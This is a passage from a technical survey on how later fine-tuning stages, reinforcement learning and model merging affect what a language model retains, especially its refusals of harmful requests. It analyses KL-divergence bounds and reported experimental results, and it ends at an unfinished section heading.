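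## Distance from the earlier model as a predictor of what is lost

If the damage from a later stage depended only on how far it moved the model, a developer could predict the damage without knowing its mechanism. When the correct answers follow the earlier model's own distribution, π₀, the damage on the earlier task's prompts, measured as the rise in loss, is exactly the KL divergence D(π₀‖π), where π is the later model's distribution. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) applies this identity to forgetting.

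Using this identity requires the earlier task's prompts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the bolder claim that the divergence on the new task's prompts predicts what the model loses elsewhere. They also offer a theory of why reinforcement learning keeps that divergence small.

### The nearest successful model

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Sample answers from a model p and discard the failures. What remains is the information projection of p onto the models that always succeed, which, as with any target of 100%, removes the failures and rescales the rest. To see why, let S be the set of successful answers and p(S) their total probability. For any q that produces only answers in S,

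D(q‖p) = D(q‖p(·|S)) − log p(S).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first term is zero only when q equals p(·|S), the filtered model. If p succeeds a quarter of the time, the filtered model's divergence from p is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Policy gradient methods, the standard algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models, sample answers from the current model and make the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, with a yes-no reward, each update is a gradient step towards imitating the filtered model. They therefore describe training as a repeated pair of projections:

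qₜ = arg min D(q‖πₜ) over all distributions q that always succeed,

πₜ₊₁ = arg min D(qₜ‖π) over all models π that the network can represent.

Under the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues, this process converges to the always-successful model with the smallest D(π‖π₀) among those the network can represent. The theorem assumes that the representable models form an exponential family, that each gives every answer a positive probability, and that at least one always succeeds. The imitation steps must also be exact, or have errors with a finite sum. If any answer counts as a failure, the second and third assumptions conflict, because a model that gives every answer a positive probability will sometimes fail. The theorem can then describe only a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues add that neural networks are not in general exponential families, which may prevent exact convergence.

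Even the nearest successful model can break an earlier constraint. The base model in the four-answer example is 50% safe and 60% helpful. Removing its unhelpful answers gives the nearest fully helpful model, with a divergence of 0.51, but lowers safety to 33%. A fully helpful model that keeps safety at 50% has a divergence of 0.57, and one that is also entirely safe has a divergence of 1.61. In this example, the models further from the base preserve more safety. The theorem doesn't show that a small divergence means little forgetting, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

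### Evidence for a forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses policy gradients and scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most sharply in mathematics.

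The researchers looked for a predictor in a much smaller network. They pretrained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on whether digits are even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different distributions could score perfectly. One supervised data set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another spread the labels over two even and two odd digits. When the researchers plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against D(π₀‖π) on digits, the results from both data sets and from reinforcement learning fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variance (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models.

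In the oracle experiment, the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate distribution nearest to the original network's for each digit and drew the supervised labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had already been through reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting as that network. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution a network is trained to match than on the training algorithm.

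The researchers also tested other predictors on the small network.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| D(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| D(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted change in weights | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

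The theorem shows that reinforcement learning minimises D(π‖π₀), but D(π₀‖π) predicts forgetting best. The difference in predictive power is small (0.93 against 0.96), and for a fully flexible model with a yes-no reward, the same model is nearest to π₀ at any given success rate, whichever divergence is used. But the two divergences can differ greatly in size. As the success rate approaches 100%, D(π‖π₀) levels off while D(π₀‖π) grows without limit, as in the earlier example of a model that always refuses. Proving that reinforcement learning minimises D(π‖π₀) therefore does not show that it keeps D(π₀‖π) small.

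The weak result for Fisher-weighted change is surprising, because the researchers computed the Fisher matrix on the earlier task, where it should approximate the relevant divergence. However, the approximation fails for large changes. Such a weighted norm also usually keeps only the matrix's diagonal, which can reverse a ranking. In the two-weight model used earlier, raising both weights equally causes half as much divergence as raising u alone, but the diagonal estimate is one and a half times as large as the estimate for u alone. The 0.58 figure is therefore evidence against a particular summary of weight change more than against the curvature account of lost safety, which uses the Fisher matrix differently.

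### Results that do not fit the law

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same relation on larger and more varied tasks. Models were trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and the paper reports the average drop on the other tasks. One supervised method trained on the starting model's own correct answers, and another on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives D(π₀‖π) on the new task, followed by the drop in percentage points.

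| Model and new task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
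| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, reinforcement learning has both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. But of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence has the larger drop in only two of the six rows. Across all 18 results, the correlation between divergence and drop is 0.52. The rank correlation is 0.54, so a curved relationship can't explain the weak fit.

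Differences between tasks explain part of this. Divergences in the hundreds are probably sums over whole answers, which grow with answer length, so 70.6 on Countdown and 61.1 on IFEval may not be comparable. But length does not obviously explain the reversals within a single row. On this evidence, KL divergence distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised training much better than it ranks supervised runs.

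*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar limitation. Evolution strategies improve a model by trying random changes to its weights and favouring those that raise the reward. Accuracy on an earlier task fell as KL divergence grew under this method, but the two showed no association under GRPO.

Penalising divergence from the earlier model on the new data does not reliably prevent the loss either. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), training on synthetic news articles lowered a 3-billion-weight Qwen model's mathematics score from 37.2% to 23.9% without a KL penalty, but only to 36.2% with one. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained on the same articles, the instruction-following score fell from 85.3% to 68.1% without the penalty and to 64.9% with it.

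### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Both Shenfeld's and Chen's teams attribute the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trains. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions, covering each combination of training with or without on-policy data and with or without training against wrong answers. Models trained with the two on-policy methods forgot less, whether or not wrong answers were used. Lai and colleagues had instead attributed the advantage to the way GRPO scales its rewards. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with REINFORCE, an older method without that scaling, learned less than those trained with GRPO but in most cases forgot about as little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following.

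Chen's team illustrate their explanation with bell curves, one for earlier knowledge and one for the new task. If the model is a single curve, reinforcement learning loses slightly more of the earlier knowledge than imitation does (0.70 against 0.64 of the overlap). If the model has two curves, imitation draws probability away from the old one and loses 0.12 of the overlap. Reinforcement learning shifts the second curve and leaves the first largely intact, but it also starts to lose earlier knowledge if the new target is far enough away.

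*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar contrast. A model that optimally imitates only new data keeps none of the old behaviour, while one that optimises the paper's reinforcement learning objective keeps some. However, the target of that objective already includes the old behaviour, so the comparison partly assumes its result.

Chen's experiments also expose a gap in the projection theory. A model trained on the starting model's own correct answers is imitating samples from the filtered model, the nearest successful one. Yet the small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it learned MMLU this way, and its divergence was nearly ten times that of the model trained with reinforcement learning. A nearby target evidently does not prevent forgetting if training on a finite sample carries the model past it. Generating new answers at the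 start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated Chen's comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learning MMLU. They found that much of the gap comes from training settings.

| Training | Gain on MMLU | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, learning rate 0.00005, batches of 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
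| Supervised, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.0 | −1.2 |

The gentler supervised run learned more than the aggressive one and showed no forgetting on average. With a 1-billion-parameter model, gentler settings reduced forgetting from 24.0 points to 2.7, but reinforcement learning still forgot less, at 0.1 points.

This result weakens the claim that learning without forgetting requires on-policy data, but it does not test the KL law. Joshi and colleagues tracked changes in the weights rather than the KL divergence, which smaller updates may also have kept low. The weight changes did not distinguish the runs that forgot a great deal from the others.

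### What a small divergence guarantees

However strong or weak these correlations are, if the divergence is small enough on the prompts where a developer measured it, the refusal rate on those prompts can change only slightly. For one prompt, let b be the earlier model's refusal rate and a the later model's.

1. Sorting answers into refusals and everything else cannot increase the divergence. So D(π‖π₀) is at least d = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).
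2. At a = b, both d and its slope with respect to a are zero. The second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is never less than 4.
3. Integrating twice gives d ≥ 2(a − b)².

Therefore

|a − b| ≤ √(D/2),

which is *Pinsker's inequality* applied to a refusal rate. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The bound holds for either direction of the divergence, because exchanging a and b leaves (a − b)² unchanged. It also holds for averages over a set of prompts, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

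The bound is nearly exact for refusal rates around 50%, where a fall to 40% requires a divergence of 0.0201. For a model that starts at 90% refusals, a D(π‖π₀) of 0.02 allows a fall only to about 83.5%. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit equal to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is looser because the chi-squared divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence.

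The bound uses the divergence over a whole answer, but training software often reports an average per token. At 0.02 per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of about 4. The bound allows any change once the divergence reaches 2, and 16 of the 18 divergences in Chen's table exceed 2.

A small average divergence can also hide large changes on a few prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises this problem for constraints on average safety loss. If 2% of prompts have a divergence of 1 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.02, but refusals on those prompts could fall from 90% to about 31%.

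Most importantly, the bound covers only the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. In the two-weight model, lowering both weights equally reduces refusals but leaves the divergence on mathematics at zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about models trained with a safety instruction in the prompt. The small divergences logged during training do not bound how often those models give unsafe answers in ordinary chat without the instruction.

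A developer who wants the guarantee for refusals can measure the divergence on harmful requests, which takes only a set of such requests and both models. *DataShield* (2026) rated harmless examples as high or low risk for safety, fine-tuned models on each group, and computed the divergence per token on the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. The models trained on low-risk examples stayed close to the original.

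### Tests on safety

Most of the benchmarks behind the forgetting law measure capabilities, and an average over them can hide a loss of safety. Joshi and colleagues report two safety scores separately, one for resistance to jailbreaks and one for correct refusal of harmful prompts. They compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model, given a worked answer, guides the model's own attempts. The table shows the runs with the best combined score for learning and retention. Its average covers nine categories, including the two for safety.

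| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of earlier abilities | Jailbreak resistance | Harmful-prompt refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry, supervised | 60.5 | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 58.7 | 13.4 | 73.0 |
| Tool use, supervised | 59.1 | 17.6 | 73.8 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 59.8 | 15.8 | 74.3 |
| Bar exam, supervised | 51.9 | 10.7 | 65.2 |
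| Bar exam, self-distillation | 56.5 | 11.8 | 70.9 |

Both safety scores fell in all six runs, while general knowledge on MMLU never changed by more than 0.4 points. After supervised training on chemistry, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the model lost a sixth of its jailbreak resistance. Self-distillation reduced safety more than supervised training did for chemistry but less for the bar exam, so on-policy data did not protect safety consistently.

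Cho and colleagues compared the safety of models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and models trained on supervised reasoning examples. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the first group and rose by 24.8 in the second. However, the two groups started from different models. Some of the reinforcement learning runs began with a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to 63% of requests in BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts, and one of those runs lowered the figure to 38%.

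A fairer comparison uses only the models that began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the same requests. That figure rose to 15.7% after reinforcement learning and to 27.5% and 50.3% in two supervised models. The increase after reinforcement learning is about four times its standard error, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that this kind of training maintains safety. The supervised models used different data, and the team did not measure KL divergence, so the comparison can't show whether distance from the earlier model explains the gap.

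*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) controlled the comparison more closely. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six objectives, using the same LoRA settings and token budgets, and tested the resulting models with five kinds of jailbreak. The attack success rates below are for training on school mathematics, averaged over all token budgets.

| Objective | Attack success rate |
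|---|---|
| ORPO (imitation plus preference pairs) | 6.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% |
| DPO | 9.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning (labels mark safe and unsafe examples) | 9.5% |
| Inoculation prompting (some prompts explicitly request bad behaviour) | 10.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 11.5% |

The KL penalty gave the highest attack success rate, with a 95% confidence interval that does not overlap the one for plain supervised training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if staying close to the earlier model preserved safety. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless write that the penalty limits vulnerability, citing slower growth at large budgets. On the other three data sets, in engineering, law and cybersecurity, the six objectives gave results too close to tell apart.

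The experiment is a weak test of distance itself. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, the team did not report the resulting divergence, and the penalty applied to the fine-tuning prompts instead of the jailbreaks. The paper's formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward divergence, although this may be a misprint. The low rate for ORPO also does not isolate the effect of the objective, because its preference pairs contrasted safe answers with unsafe ones and so continued the safety training.

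The same models gave a different result on personality questionnaires. Plain supervised training increased agreement with narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic statements at the largest budgets, but training with the KL penalty did not change it significantly at any budget.

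## Merging separately trained models instead of training them in sequence

A developer can avoid choosing a training order by training a separate copy of the starting model for each objective, then combining the copies' weights into one model without further training. *Model merging* takes as many training runs as a sequence does, but the runs can happen at the same time and in different organisations, without anyone sharing data. The order in which the copies are listed doesn't affect the result, so developers don't need to ask whether the training stages commute, though the merged model may not meet every constraint.

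### Averaging weights and adding weight differences

Let θ₀ be the weights of the starting model and θ₁ to θ_M the weights of the fine-tuned copies. *Weight averaging* takes

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Mθ_M,

where the coefficients w are positive and add up to one.

*Task arithmetic*, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced, works with weight differences. The *task vector* of copy i is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the merged model is

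θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_M).

The developer picks the scale λ by testing on held-out data. Setting λ = 1/M gives the plain average, while λ = 1 applies every change in full.

*Fisher-weighted averaging* comes from Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*. It looks for the weights that minimise

½ Σ (θ − θᵢ)ᵀ Fᵢ (θ − θᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the Fisher matrix of copy i on its own task. To second order, this is the sum of the KL divergences between the merged model and each copy, with each divergence measured on that copy's own prompts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

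θ = (F₁ + … + F_M)⁻¹ (F₁θ₁ + … + F_Mθ_M).

If every Fᵢ is the same multiple of the identity matrix, this reduces to the plain average. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) credits this observation to Matena and Raffel. The full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so Matena and Raffel keep only its diagonal. Each weight then becomes an average of the copies' values, in which a copy counts for more if its answers are more sensitive to that weight.

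The two-weight model used earlier shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Its log-odds are u for refusing a harmful request and v − u for solving a mathematics problem. Both weights start at zero, and the target for both tasks is 90%.

| Model | u | v | Refuses the harmful request | Solves the mathematics problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on safety | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Trained on mathematics | −1.1 | 1.1 | 25% | 90% |
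| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 63% | 50% |
| Both differences added, λ = 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 75% | 50% |
| Fisher-weighted, diagonal only | 0.55 | 1.1 | 63% | 63% |
| Fisher-weighted, full matrix | 2.2 | 4.4 | 90% | 90% |

Training in sequence would at least have met the last target, whereas averaging and adding meet neither target. No value of λ helps with the mathematics target, because the sum of the two task vectors raises u and v equally and leaves v − u at zero. With separate coefficients, three times the safety vector plus four times the mathematics vector gives the setting that meets both targets, but averaging never uses coefficients above one.

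Merging with the full Fisher matrix gives that setting because each copy's matrix is zero for changes that don't affect its own task. The safety copy therefore determines only u, and the mathematics copy determines only v − u. The diagonal version loses this information because it treats u and v separately. The full version is exact here only because the log-odds are linear in the weights. In a neural network, the Fisher matrix describes sensitivity only near the weights where the developer computed it, so Matena and Raffel restrict their method to copies that started from the same model.

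Estimating even the diagonal of the Fisher matrix takes extra computation. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces it with the running average of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep. Merging worked considerably better with this substitute than with the usual estimate, though the substitute could perform worse when the copies were not fully trained.

### Merging after one small step

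After one small gradient step on each objective, the merged weights are θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B). Training on A and then B gives the same weights plus only a second-order term, η²H_B g_A. Sweeney uses the merged weights as the reference point for predicting which training order is better.

In the two-weight model with η = 0.1, the merged model refuses 50% of the time, midway between the refusal rates from the two training orders. A safety step alone gives 55.5%. Merging removes the effect of training order but not the interference, because the first-order change in the safety loss, −η(g_A·g_A + g_A·g_B), is the same for the merged model and both sequences.

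The merged model is also exactly what one step of joint training on the sum of the two losses would produce. The two methods part at the second step. Two joint steps end at a point that differs from the merger of two separate two-step runs by

η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A),

to leading order. In joint training, each objective's gradient changes in response to the movement that the other objective caused. Separate runs lack this correction, and over a long run the omission can become large. At convergence, joint training brings the two-weight model to 90% on both tasks, while adding the separately trained differences leaves it at 75% and 50%.

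### Combining answers instead of weights

Merging combines models' weights, but a developer cares about the resulting distribution over answers. That distribution can be compared with two simple combinations of the original models' distributions. A *mixture* averages the probabilities, which is the same as picking one of the models at random for each request. A *geometric average* multiplies the models' probabilities for each answer, takes the square root (for two models) and rescales the results so they sum to one.

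In the four-answer example, two models start from the base model. One is trained to multiply the odds of safe answers by nine, and the other to do the same for helpful answers.

| Model | Safe, helpful | Safe, unhelpful | Unsafe, helpful | Unsafe, unhelpful | Total safe | Total helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 0.360 | 0.540 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 90% | 44% |
| Helpful model | 0.310 | 0.052 | 0.621 | 0.017 | 36.2% | 93.1% |
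| Equal mixture | 0.335 | 0.296 | 0.350 | 0.019 | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Equal geometric average | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 67.5% | 75% |
| Product divided by the base | 0.717 | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.004 | 83.6% | 87.6% |

The mixture's rates are averages of the two models' rates, so any share given to the helpful model lowers safety below 90%. The geometric average applies each tilt at half strength, tripling the weight of safe answers and separately tripling that of helpful answers. It happens to score higher than the mixture on both safety and helpfulness here, but it is still well short of 90% safe.

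The last row multiplies the two distributions and divides by the base, which applies both tilts at full strength. The result is the same model that training on the two penalised rewards in sequence would give, with each round using the previous model as its reference. The corresponding operation on weights is task arithmetic with λ = 1. Raising the safety tilt to the power 1.27 and the helpfulness tilt to the power 1.14 would give the joint projection, with 90% on both. No average of the two models can reach that projection, because an average never applies a tilt at more than its original strength.

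Mixtures and geometric averages also differ when one model never gives certain answers. If the safe model gave unsafe answers zero probability, the geometric average would too, and it would be 100% safe and 66.7% helpful. The mixture would be only 68.1% safe, because half its answers would still come from the helpful model.

The difference reflects the two directions of KL divergence. The mixture is the distribution m with the smallest average D(pᵢ‖m) from the original models, and the geometric average is the one with the smallest average D(m‖pᵢ). For the second, with g as the geometric average and Z its normalising constant,

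½D(m‖p_A) + ½D(m‖p_B) = D(m‖g) − log Z,

which is smallest when m equals g.

### Why weight averaging need match neither

Averaging weights would give exactly the geometric average if the logarithm of each answer's probability were linear in the weights, apart from the normalising constant. The two-weight model has this property, so averaging its two copies gives 63% refusals, the same as the geometric average, whereas a mixture would give 57.5%.

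Two models can both satisfy a constraint that the average of their weights violates, because neural networks multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next, so their outputs are not linear in their weights. Suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers, and its log-odds of refusal equal w₁w₂. A copy with weights (1.48, 1.48) refuses 90% of the time, and so does a copy with weights (−1.48, −1.48). Averaging their weights gives (0, 0), and the resulting model refuses 50% of the time. A mixture or geometric average of their answer distributions would still refuse 90% of the time.

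Such failures are less likely when the copies stay close to a common starting point. For small enough changes, weight averages, mixtures and geometric averages all agree to first order. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that, in task arithmetic, the internal features of a model with two added task vectors are approximately a sum of the features of two models with one vector each. If next-token scores combined in the same way, weight averaging would resemble a geometric average at each token. This would still differ from a geometric average over whole answers, because the software rescales the probabilities separately at every token.

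### Experiments with task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, on each of eight image classification tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Models made by adding two task vectors achieved, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the copies trained on each task. The best model made by adding all eight achieved 91.2%. The task vectors were close to perpendicular, with the largest overlaps between similar tasks, such as the digit recognition tasks.

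These tasks resemble stages on separate prompts, since each has its own kind of image. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identify *weight disentanglement* as the crucial condition for success with such models, meaning that a task's vector changes the model's output on that task's inputs but not on other tasks' inputs. They also found that fine-tuning a linearised version of the model strengthens disentanglement and improves the merged models. But linearity alone isn't sufficient. The two-weight model is linear, and its mathematics vector still lowers refusals from 50% to 25%.

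Subtracting a task vector can remove a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
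| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The subtraction removed most of the toxicity and barely worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, while training directly against toxic text made the model unusable. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, which shows that the vector's direction mattered. The toxicity figures come from 1,000 outputs per model, so the gap between 1.8% and 0.8% is only about twice its standard error.

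### Merging compared with joint training

The most direct comparisons between merging and joint training use several reward models. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one copy of a model on each reward, then average the copies' weights, varying the coefficients to get different trade-offs between the rewards. Joint training requires training a new model for each trade-off, on a weighted sum of the rewards.

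Their method relies on the hypothesis that, for every reward R_k and all coefficients w that add up to one,

R_k(Σ wᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢR_k(θᵢ).

The right-hand side is the average reward of a mixture of the copies' answers. The hypothesis is therefore that averaging weights does at least as well as picking a copy at random. For the safe and helpful models in the four-answer example, it would guarantee only 63.1% safe answers. It is a useful condition for trading off rewards but a weak one for preserving a constraint.

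Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, which they first trained on Alpaca instructions. With two rewards for summaries, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the two copies' scores, as the hypothesis requires. Their results were also close to those of joint training on a measure of the area by which a set of models falls short of an ideal point, where lower is better. Joint training did slightly better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367), and averaging did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

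Averaging did worse when the rewards conflicted. In image captioning, training on one of the five rewards, METEOR, lowered the others, and joint training then gave better trade-offs than averaging. Rame and colleagues suggest that opposed rewards move the copies further apart, where averaging is less reliable. They also work out the ideal case in which each reward falls off as ηᵢ times the squared distance from θᵢ. The optimum for a weighted sum of rewards with coefficients μᵢ is then

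θ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ,

a curvature-weighted average of the same form as Fisher-weighted averaging. The result assumes that each reward is equally sensitive in every direction. In the two-weight model the two tasks are sensitive in different directions, and the joint solution (2.2, 4.4) lies off the line between the two copies.

A newer comparison is less favourable to averaging weights. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) propose MAESTRO, a single model that takes the desired trade-off from the prompt. They train it jointly on the weighted rewards, concentrating on the trade-offs it currently handles worst. They compare it with two methods that merge weights. Rewarded soups average one copy trained on each reward, and Bone Soups average copies that were each trained on a 70/30 blend of rewards. They also test Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, which are other ways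 to build a single adjustable model. The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness rewards on prompts from BeaverTails, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Area of trade-offs covered | Reward at the worst-served trade-off | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
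| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Higher is better in the first two columns. MAESTRO's form of joint training beat both kinds of merging and took about half the computation, since it needed one run instead of two. But both kinds of merging covered a larger area than the other two adjustable models, so training a single model to handle all the trade-offs isn't always better than merging. Training a separate model for each of the eleven trade-offs took 102 GPU hours. On a summarisation task with two nearly unrelated rewards, MAESTRO and Bone Soups covered almost the same area (1.48 and 1.47).

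All these scores come from reward models, and the main ones come from the reward models used in training. They measure how well each method trades one reward for another, but not how often a merged model refuses harmful requests.

### Merging compared with both joint and sequential training

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared model merging with two alternatives, joint DPO and a sequence of DPO stages. They started from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and trained all the weights. Joint training used ten preference data sets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The corresponding mergers combined five copies of a model, each trained on the data for one objective or pair of objectives. The DPO sequence targeted helpfulness and honesty first, then helpfulness and harmlessness, then helpfulness alone.

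Their harmlessness score averages two different measures, the share of safe answers to harmful requests (Salad-Bench) and how readily the model answers harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench). The table shows them separately for the Llama model. RESM, Yang and colleagues' own merging method, keeps the main directions of each weight difference and adjusts them so that they overlap less.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Safe answers | Willingness on harmless requests | Average helpfulness |
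|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 27.0 | 58.8 |
| Joint, with conflicting data filtered out | 92.1 | 50.1 | 60.4 |
| Five copies, rewarded soup | 90.9 | 50.1 | 59.9 |
| Five copies, task arithmetic | 91.4 | 28.3 | 58.8 |
| Five copies, RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 59.6 |
| Three stages in sequence | 90.6 | 71.6 | 58.7 |
| Merged for the same three stages, rewarded soup | 89.3 | 62.8 | 59.4 |
| Merged for the same three stages, task arithmetic | 86.1 | 85.0 | 56.7 |
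| Merged for the same three stages, RESM | 89.3 | 75.3 | 60.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is at least as good as joint training, and that RESM is the best method. That result depends heavily on the models' willingness to answer harmless requests. In the three-stage comparison, task arithmetic raised the combined harmlessness score by 45% relative to the original model, but the share of safe answers fell by five percentage points. A developer with a separate constraint on safe answers would consider this a loss.

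On safe answers alone, neither merging nor joint training is consistently better. With five copies, joint training scored slightly higher than the three mergers shown for Llama, but for Mistral, task arithmetic reached 83.9% and joint training 81.9%. With 1,817 harmful requests, differences of one or two points are within sampling error.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, sequential training preserved safety better than merging did, even though the sequence ended with a helpfulness stage. They tried 13 merging methods on each of the two models, and 25 of the 26 merged models gave fewer safe answers than the corresponding sequentially trained model, though many of the gaps were small. For Mistral, 80.8% of answers were safe after sequential training, compared with 77.9% to 79.9% after merging.

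Yang and colleagues ran the stages in only one order, so the experiment can't show whether a different order would change the result. They also don't state whether the merged models were trained separately or were the checkpoints saved after each of the three stages. The three checkpoints' willingness scores average 63, close to the rewarded soup's 62.8, while separately trained copies averaged 47, which suggests that they merged the checkpoints. If so, the experiment compares the last checkpoint with an average of all three.

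On either reading, task arithmetic produced a Llama model that was less safe than any of the models it combined. It answered safely 86.1% of the time, compared with at least 89.8% for every model that may have been merged. A mixture of those models' answers would have been at least as safe as the least safe model. Task arithmetic can produce a less safe result because adding the weight differences together may move the merged model further from the starting point than any single fine-tuned copy.

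### Losing safety through a merger

Safe models may not compensate for an unsafe one when they are merged. Suppose three models refuse 90% of harmful requests and a fourth refuses only 10%. An equal mixture refuses 70% of the time and an equal geometric average 75%, so neither meets a 90% constraint. In a 2024 paper on safety in merging, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues use safety data to choose the merging ratios. Yang and colleagues describe the spread of toxic behaviour through merging as a critical barrier.

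The unsafe model can be the one from before safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) studies averages of a chat model and its base model. For Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base model's share rose, and settled around the base models' level of about 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, so merging weakened the behavioural constraint without adding dangerous knowledge.

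The paper also argues that merging a base model with its chat version must produce a model at least as safe as the base. The measurements support this for the two model families, but it doesn't follow in general, because a network made by averaging two models' weights can refuse less often than either of them. The argument would work for a mixture of the two models' answers, provided the chat version is the safer one.

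### Restoring safety with a merger

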